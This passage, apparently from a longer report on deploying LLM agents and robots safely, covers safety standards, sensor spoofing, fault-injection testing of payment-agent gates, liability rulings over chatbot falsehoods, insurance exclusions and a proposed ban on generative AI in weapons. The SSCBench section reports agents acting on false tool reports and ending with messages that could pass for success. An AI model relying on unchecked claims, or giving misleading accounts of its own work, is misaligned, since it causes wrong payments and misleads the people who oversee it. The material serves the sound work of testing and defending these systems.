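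Another approach is to adjust the threshold during use. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) first tests whether new prediction errors match the calibration data, and switches to an adaptive method if they don't. Adaptive methods generally widen the set of options after a mistake and narrow it after successes. They need feedback on their errors, which is limited when a person corrects the robot only now and then. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the method to this kind of occasional feedback.

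Adaptive methods usually guarantee an average error rate over a long period. That guarantee is reasonable for errors like misplaced groceries, but not for serious burns, because a month without errors doesn't undo an injury.

### What standards and machinery law require

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main safety standard for industrial robots. It requires safety functions such as protective stops and speed limits, and sets how reliable their control systems must be. By default, the 2011 edition required performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. The 2025 edition explicitly states the requirements for individual safety functions and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety.

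A million hours is about 114 years. A planner that makes one decision a minute and gets 0.1% of them wrong will make a mistake about every 17 hours. The standard doesn't forbid using such a planner, but the protective functions can't depend on it. The failure rate covers only random hardware faults, not the possibility that the engineer wrote the wrong rule.

The new edition includes material from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, for spaces that people and robots share. According to *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), that specification defines ways for people and robots to work together and lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. One approach is to slow or stop the robot when a person comes close, and another is to limit the force of any contact.

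The first approach adds the person's movement to the stopping calculation. The robot in the example needs 0.95 seconds to stop from 1.5 m/s. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, a common design assumption, covers 1.52 m in that time. The required separation therefore rises from 0.86 m to about 2.4 m, before any allowance for measurement error.

The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires that faults in a machine's hardware or software not lead to dangerous situations, and that control systems withstand foreseeable malicious attacks. A machine with self-evolving behaviour or some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must fix the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a danger, so a robot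 would not comply if its language model could rewrite its speed limit.

The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a model that stops learning before sale. A manufacturer can avoid much of the question by using fixed code for the safety function and using the learned model only for planning.

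Neither the standard nor the regulation specifically covers a robot handing over the wrong bottle. The manufacturer has to identify that hazard in the risk assessment, and one who thinks only about collisions may miss it.

### How wrong sensor data defeats each layer

All these layers act on an estimate of the robot's surroundings, so an error in that estimate can cause a collision even when the safety filter's mathematics is correct. Suppose an obstacle is 0.5 m away but the sensor reports 0.8 m. The filter then permits about 1.43 m/s instead of 1.07 m/s, and when the robot brakes it hits the obstacle at about 1.1 m/s.

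| Layer | Sensor error | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The position estimate drifts | The monitor switches too late for the trusted controller to recover |
| Barrier function | The measured distance is 0.3 m too long | The robot brakes too late |
| RoboGuard | The map omits a person | No rule protects that person |
| EMBGuard | A lit stove is outside the picture | The guard approves a dangerous step |
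| KnowNo | The camera detects only one of two bowls | One option remains and the robot doesn't ask |

Attackers can cause such errors. Feng and colleagues describe laser signals that interfere with a robot's obstacle detection and false GPS signals that corrupt its estimate of its position. They note that a chance reflection can cause the same failure as an attacker's laser pulse.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) shows how much a safety filter can depend on perception. Its filters take a written safety rule and correct a robot arm's movements. They reduced collisions both when given the exact positions of obstacles and when working from camera images, but with images the collision rate remained high on two tasks, grabbing and wiping.

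Better software can't recover information that the sensors never collected. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for two situations that look similar but need opposite decisions, such as an open doorway and a closed glass door:

chance of allowing the unsafe action + chance of refusing the safe one + δ ≥ 1

Here δ measures how well the sensors can tell the situations apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If a camera can't distinguish the glass from the opening, δ is 0, so a gate that refuses no more than 10% of open doorways must let the robot drive at the glass at least 90% of the time. An ultrasonic sensor, which detects glass, could raise δ to 0.95 and allow both error rates to be low.

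Adding a second camera of the same kind helps much less. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that identical copies share design faults, and recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause, such as fog, both miss the same person about once in 10,000 cases, instead of once in a million if their misses were independent.

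An engineer can also subtract the largest likely measurement error from every measured distance. For the obstacle at 0.5 m, allowing for an error of 0.3 m would have prevented the collision, but it would also make the robot slower whenever the reading was right. Limits on motor force, soft padding and a lightweight arm protect people even when every camera has missed them. None of these measures would detect acid in the saline bottle, and a barcode reader would miss it too if the bottle had the wrong label.

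## Testing the guardrails and deciding whether to deploy

A few weeks without an incident don't prove that a payment agent's guardrails work, because the model may not have made a dangerous mistake yet. If 2% of its proposed payments rest on a false action-critical claim, a firm would have to process about 20,000 payments to see 400 such claims. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which studies communication between agents, points out that many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Engineers therefore insert faults on purpose and observe the effects, a method known as fault injection.

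### Inserting false claims

A firm could test a payment agent as follows:

1. Copy the whole system, including the gate, and connect the copy to a simulated bank.
2. Have the agent propose a payment for a real invoice. Before the proposal reaches the gate, replace one action-critical value with a false one, such as another supplier's account number.
3. Run the same invoice without the change. Gurram used paired runs like this to separate the effect of a wrong argument from the agent's ordinary failures. The clean run also reveals whether the gate blocks correct payments.
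4. Count the false payments that reach the simulated bank.
5. Repeat the test with fresh invoices whenever the model, the prompts, the tools or the checkers change.

Changing the proposal tests only the gate, so the firm should also plant false values in documents and tool results, which the model and the checkers may both accept. With a simulated robot, testers can remove an object, swap two bottles or cover a camera, then count the unsafe commands that reach the motors.

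Tests should include different kinds of faults. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent setups with 12 kinds of fault. On average, they passed between 8.6 and 10 out of 10 tests when a tool failed outright, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when a tool returned bad data. A test with only time-outs and error messages would have made these agents look much safer than they were. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also rewords the user's request, adds distracting details and changes instructions partway through a task. Testers should rename tools too, since hallucination escape can make a fix backfire once the names change.

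*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined what such tests can prove, using 1,191 runs of simulated airline and shop tasks with five recent models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. One kind of test altered a booking so that the return flight came before the outbound one. The agents relied on the impossible date in all 149 runs analysed, although both dates were in the same record. In another kind, a tool falsely reported that it had changed a booking, and the agents relied on the report in 101 of 141 runs. The agents repeated the tools' output correctly, so these errors were not hallucinations, but a gate would still have to stop any harmful action that followed.

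In 17 of those 101 runs, the agent had seen evidence against the false report before relying on it. In 27 it saw the evidence only afterward, and in 57 it never saw any. An agent that ignores a contradiction needs a different remedy from one that never looks the booking up, so testers should record when the evidence appeared as well as counting the failures. They also shouldn't judge a run by its ending, because in 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer endorsed the false report by the end, and its closing message could have passed for a success.

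Small changes to the system had large effects. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the booking again, the number of runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 of 115 to all 115. Even when nothing changed, the evidence arrived at different stages in different runs for 11 of 89 combinations of case and model, so one run per case is not enough.

Scoring can also introduce errors. The study's automatic labels for whether an agent had relied on the false claim matched the human reviewers' final verdict in 111 of 120 runs. A scoring error of 7.5% would be too large to measure a pass rate of 0.75% reliably. Ordinary code should therefore count the payments that arrive at the simulated bank, because counting them doesn't require interpreting what the agent wrote.

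### What zero failures prove

If the gate blocks every inserted falsehood in n independent tests, its true pass rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the pass rate p at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show that the pass rate is below 0.75%, the limit in the earlier invoice example, the firm therefore needs to insert about 400 falsehoods and have none get through. If one gets through, it needs about 630 tests, and if two do, about 840. The firm should set the number of tests beforehand, because adding tests until the result looks good makes the calculated limit too low. After repairing a fault, it needs new cases, since rerunning the old ones may show only that the repair works on those cases.

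A low limit on the overall failure rate can hide a higher failure rate for one kind of error. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,700 attacks on their improved checkers and none got past the gate, which puts the upper limit on the attacks' success rate at 0.22%. But there were 17 kinds of attack with 100 tests each, so the limit for any single kind is 2.6%, or 7.0% after a correction for making 17 estimates at once. A firm whose model mostly misreads account numbers therefore needs 400 tests with wrong account numbers rather than 400 spread over every possible error.

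The tests also have to be independent. Ten variations on one invoice may all pass or fail together, which makes them worth fewer than ten tests:

effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of variations per invoice and r is the correlation between their results. With 40 invoices, ten variations of each and a correlation of 0.5, 400 tests provide about as much information as 73 independent tests, and the upper limit rises from 0.75% to about 4%.

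Old test results remain useful after a change of model, because a gate of fixed code treats a given proposal the same way whichever model wrote it. But a new model may make mistakes that the old tests rarely included. The firm can keep testing after launch by adding a few marked false invoices to the live queue each day, with a final block to stop any that pass from reaching the bank.

### The expected loss

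With a pass rate in hand, the firm can estimate what mistakes will cost:

expected loss = payments × share with a false critical claim × pass rate × loss per mistake

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 payments a month, 2% of them rest on a false action-critical claim, and each mistake costs $500. Without a gate, 200 wrong payments go out and the firm loses $100,000 a month. With a pass rate of 0.75%, an average of 1.5 go out:

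10,000 × 0.02 × 0.0075 × $500 = $750

If the gate also wrongly holds 8% of the correct payments, a clerk has to review those 784 payments as well as about 198 real errors. At $2 each, the reviews cost roughly $1,960 a month, more than the remaining mistakes cost. If each correct payment saves the firm $5 of a clerk's time, the agent saves $49,000 a month. After the cost of mistakes and reviews, the firm gains about $46,000 a month with the gate and loses about $51,000 without it. On these figures, it should deploy the agent only with the gate.

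### Where the estimate breaks

Very different risks can have the same average loss of $500 per mistake. Suppose 999 mistakes in 1,000 cost $100 each and the remaining one costs $400,100. The average is still $500. In most months the firm would lose a few hundred dollars at most, but each year it would have about a 1.8% chance of losing $400,100 in one payment, which might put a small firm out of business.

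Past records may not include the large mistake. A sample of 500 mistakes would miss it about 61% of the time, and the firm would then estimate the average loss at $100. Capping payments works better here than taking a larger sample. With a $5,000 cap on each payment, the true average loss falls to about $105, and no single payment can ruin the firm.

The second weakness is that the model and the checker can make the same error. Suppose 10 of the 200 false claims each month come from smudged scans, and the checker misreads those scans in the same way as the model. The gate lets those 10 claims through, along with about 1.4 of the other 190, and the expected loss rises from $750 to about $5,700. The 400 tests would miss this unless they included documents that the model had misread on its own.

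Shared errors also arrive in clumps. If a large supplier changes its invoice layout and both programs misread the new one, every payment to that supplier may be wrong until somebody notices. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how one badly adjusted AI camera in manufacturing can approve a whole defective production run and lead to thousands of identical claims. An average of 1.5 mistakes a month could therefore mean almost none for years, then hundreds in a week.

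### Who pays for a false statement

The law determines whether the firm, its customers or the model's developer bears these losses. Most rulings so far concern chatbots that made false statements, not agents that moved money.

In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about fares. According to its answer, Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

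The tribunal expected the airline to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and didn't expect customers to check one part of the airline's website against another. The ruling is often cited as a hallucination case, but Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, and the decision doesn't establish that the chatbot ran on a language model.

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot fared better in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which dismissed a claim against it. The chatbot had given wrong information about a university campus, insisted it was right, and promised 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* says the plaintiff was the student, while 中财网 says it was a student's relative surnamed Liang. The court found that an AI is not a legal person, so the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. It also treated the chatbot as a service,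 which makes the company liable only if it was at fault.

The court expected the company to screen strictly for illegal content, but not to check every ordinary statement, which it considered beyond current technology. The company had warned users about errors and taken steps to reduce them, and the plaintiff had shown no actual harm.

The Nanjing court expected more of the search company whose app falsely described a man as a convicted criminal. According to 中财网, the court reasoned that the company was the producer and publisher of the answer because it had actively combined and processed information and displayed the result, so it owed a higher duty to review content and prevent harm. A commentary on the same page reconciles the two rulings by linking a provider's duty to how much it controls and processes the information. That is plausible, although a chatbot that answers from memory also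 produces its own text.

People who pass on false output can also be liable. A district court in Hangzhou ordered a blogger to pay 30,000 yuan for an AI-written article that presented an unrelated business as an important subsidiary of a well-known company. The blogger knew that the text came from an AI and might be wrong, but did not check it or clearly label it.

In the US case *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Riehl had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the claim, and Walters had suffered no measurable loss. The judge expected OpenAI to take reasonable precautions but rejected the argument that releasing a model that can make mistakes is negligent in itself.

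German law can give a victim a quicker remedy. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed on X that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers. The court treated the post as the company's own statement. Good precautions would not have been a defence, because a German court can order someone to stop repeating a falsehood without finding that they were careless, although damages normally require fault.

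The rulings on hallucinations are too few and too different to establish a trend. Cai concludes that courts are increasingly holding AI providers responsible for managing the risk, but the developers won both the Hangzhou campus case and *Walters*. Precautions mattered in both cases, so a firm that keeps records of its tests has better evidence of care than one that relies on a disclaimer. The Air Canada ruling is the most relevant to a firm whose chatbot serves its own customers.

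### Payments made by a customer's agent

When a consumer's own agent sends money to the wrong account, the consumer may have to bear the loss. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that several large US banks have warned customers of this. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who gave an agent their login details would bear the losses. The bank also blocks outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts, according to Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*.

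US rules protect consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally not against transfers made by someone they gave their login to. It is unsettled whether those rules treat a software agent like a person.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to "after 8 December". Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules.

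The directive treats software as a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that develops an agent, or sells one under its own brand, counts as the manufacturer. It is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless, and its terms of service can't exclude that liability. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, although courts can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

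Only individuals can claim, not companies. They can claim for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that they don't use for work, but not for purely financial losses. A patient injured because of a defective AI scribe or a worker hit by a robot might have a claim. A family whose agent paid the wrong account would not, and neither would PocketOS for its deleted database. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

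It is also uncertain when a hallucination makes a product defective. The test is whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a court could decide that people should expect some errors from a chatbot but not from a medication pump.

The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back.

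### What insurers exclude and cover

Until recently, many insurance policies covered losses from AI because nothing in them excluded such losses. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms in the US, introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the coverage each one removes when a loss arises from generative AI.

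| Form | Cover removed |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a firm's products or completed work |

According to Lyons, the definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. A robot that uses a language model to plan could easily meet this definition, and its owner might then have no general liability cover for an injury.

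These forms matter less to a company whose agent pays the wrong supplier, because general liability policies usually don't cover purely financial losses. The law firm Fenwick notes that liability for software errors traditionally fell under technology errors-and-omissions policies. Another law firm, Jones Day (2026), argues that cyber or property policies may cover lost business when an AI system fails.

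But insurers are restricting professional policies too. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for professional, directors' and fiduciary policies removes cover for almost any use of AI, including a failure to notice that someone else's content was AI-generated. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are becoming more common in general and professional liability policies. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found that most insurers' wording still doesn't mention AI, which may lead to disputes over claims. As of July 2026, no leading court case had tested the new exclusions.

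Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk. That risk is hard to price because insurers have few past losses from which to set a premium. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. A firm's own test results may therefore be the best evidence that it or its insurer has. Before deployment, the firm should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a payment, a deletion or an injury that an agent causes.

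### Cummings's proposed ban

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the engineer Mary Cummings argues that governments should prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon, even as an assistive tool. She extends the argument to every safety-critical system, which she defines as one that could directly or indirectly lead to injury or death.

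She argues that dangerous situations are often uncertain and that a system needs sound judgement to handle them. In her view, generative AI lacks that judgement and adds uncertainty of its own, because nobody can predict when it will hallucinate. She also argues that human supervisors can't make up for this, because people who receive many false reports under time pressure become overloaded and start to follow the machine without question.

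Cummings would lift the ban once researchers have models that predict when a hallucination is likely and how large the error will be, and engineers have a new science of testing and certification. This would include physical test ranges where engineers can expose systems to rare situations under controlled conditions.

Much of the evidence for poor judgement comes from tests of GPT-4, a model from 2023. It succeeded in about 12% of attempts in one planning study and 10.3% in a test of route planning, but those results are out of date. In the DESPITE tests, Gemini 3 Pro Preview found a workable plan for almost every household task. Although the tasks were different, the argument that language models can't plan no longer holds.

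Her argument holds without that evidence, because it rests mainly on unpredictability. Gemini's plans were workable, but many were dangerous. Detectors can now flag some false outputs, but they miss many confident errors, and battlefields rarely resemble the situations used to calibrate the detectors. The evidence against relying on supervision has also become stronger since she wrote. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to reject a clearly dangerous command, even though they faced no enemy or deadline.

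Her comparison with self-driving cars is less convincing. She notes that cars that braked for nonexistent objects had about twice as many crashes as cars that missed real ones, and that remote staff still have to help. But these cars mostly used AI other than language models, and the crash counts can't be compared without knowing the distance driven. In 2025, Waymo's own researchers reported fewer injuries per mile than human drivers would be expected to cause on the same roads, which suggests that a learned system can be safer than people even if it sometimes errs unpredictably.

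Cummings acknowledges the objection that developers discover many failures only in real use, so a ban could delay the improvements it requires. She proposes test ranges to address this, but they can include only the situations that somebody thought to build.

### Whether outside layers are enough

The strongest argument against a general ban is that engineers don't have to predict a component's errors if they can limit the effects. A payment cap of $5,000 a day holds whether the model is right 99% of the time or never. A verified safety filter can keep a robot arm below a certain speed near people whatever the planner outputs, provided the sensors detect the people. Cummings's rule would prohibit a slow warehouse robot with such a filter, even though the filter's guarantee doesn't depend on predicting hallucinations. For systems like this, requiring proof that the limits hold seems better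 than a ban.

The reply is weakest when the harm depends on what an object is. For example, limits on distance and speed can't stop a robot from handing over the wrong bottle, though a barcode check might.

Weapons are the extreme case. Cummings gives the example of a drone that labels a truck as a tank with high confidence. Fixed code can confine the weapon to an area or a period of time, but the safety of everyone inside those limits still depends on the label being correct. Enemy targets have no barcode to check the label against, and a second sensor can fail together with the first because the enemy may disguise one object as another. A person could confirm each target, but may repeat the error when given only seconds to decide and the same misleading image.

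Testing can't easily show that a weapon very rarely misidentifies targets. To show with 95% confidence that it misidentifies fewer than 1 in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 representative trials without an error. The trials would stop being representative as soon as the enemy changed its disguises.
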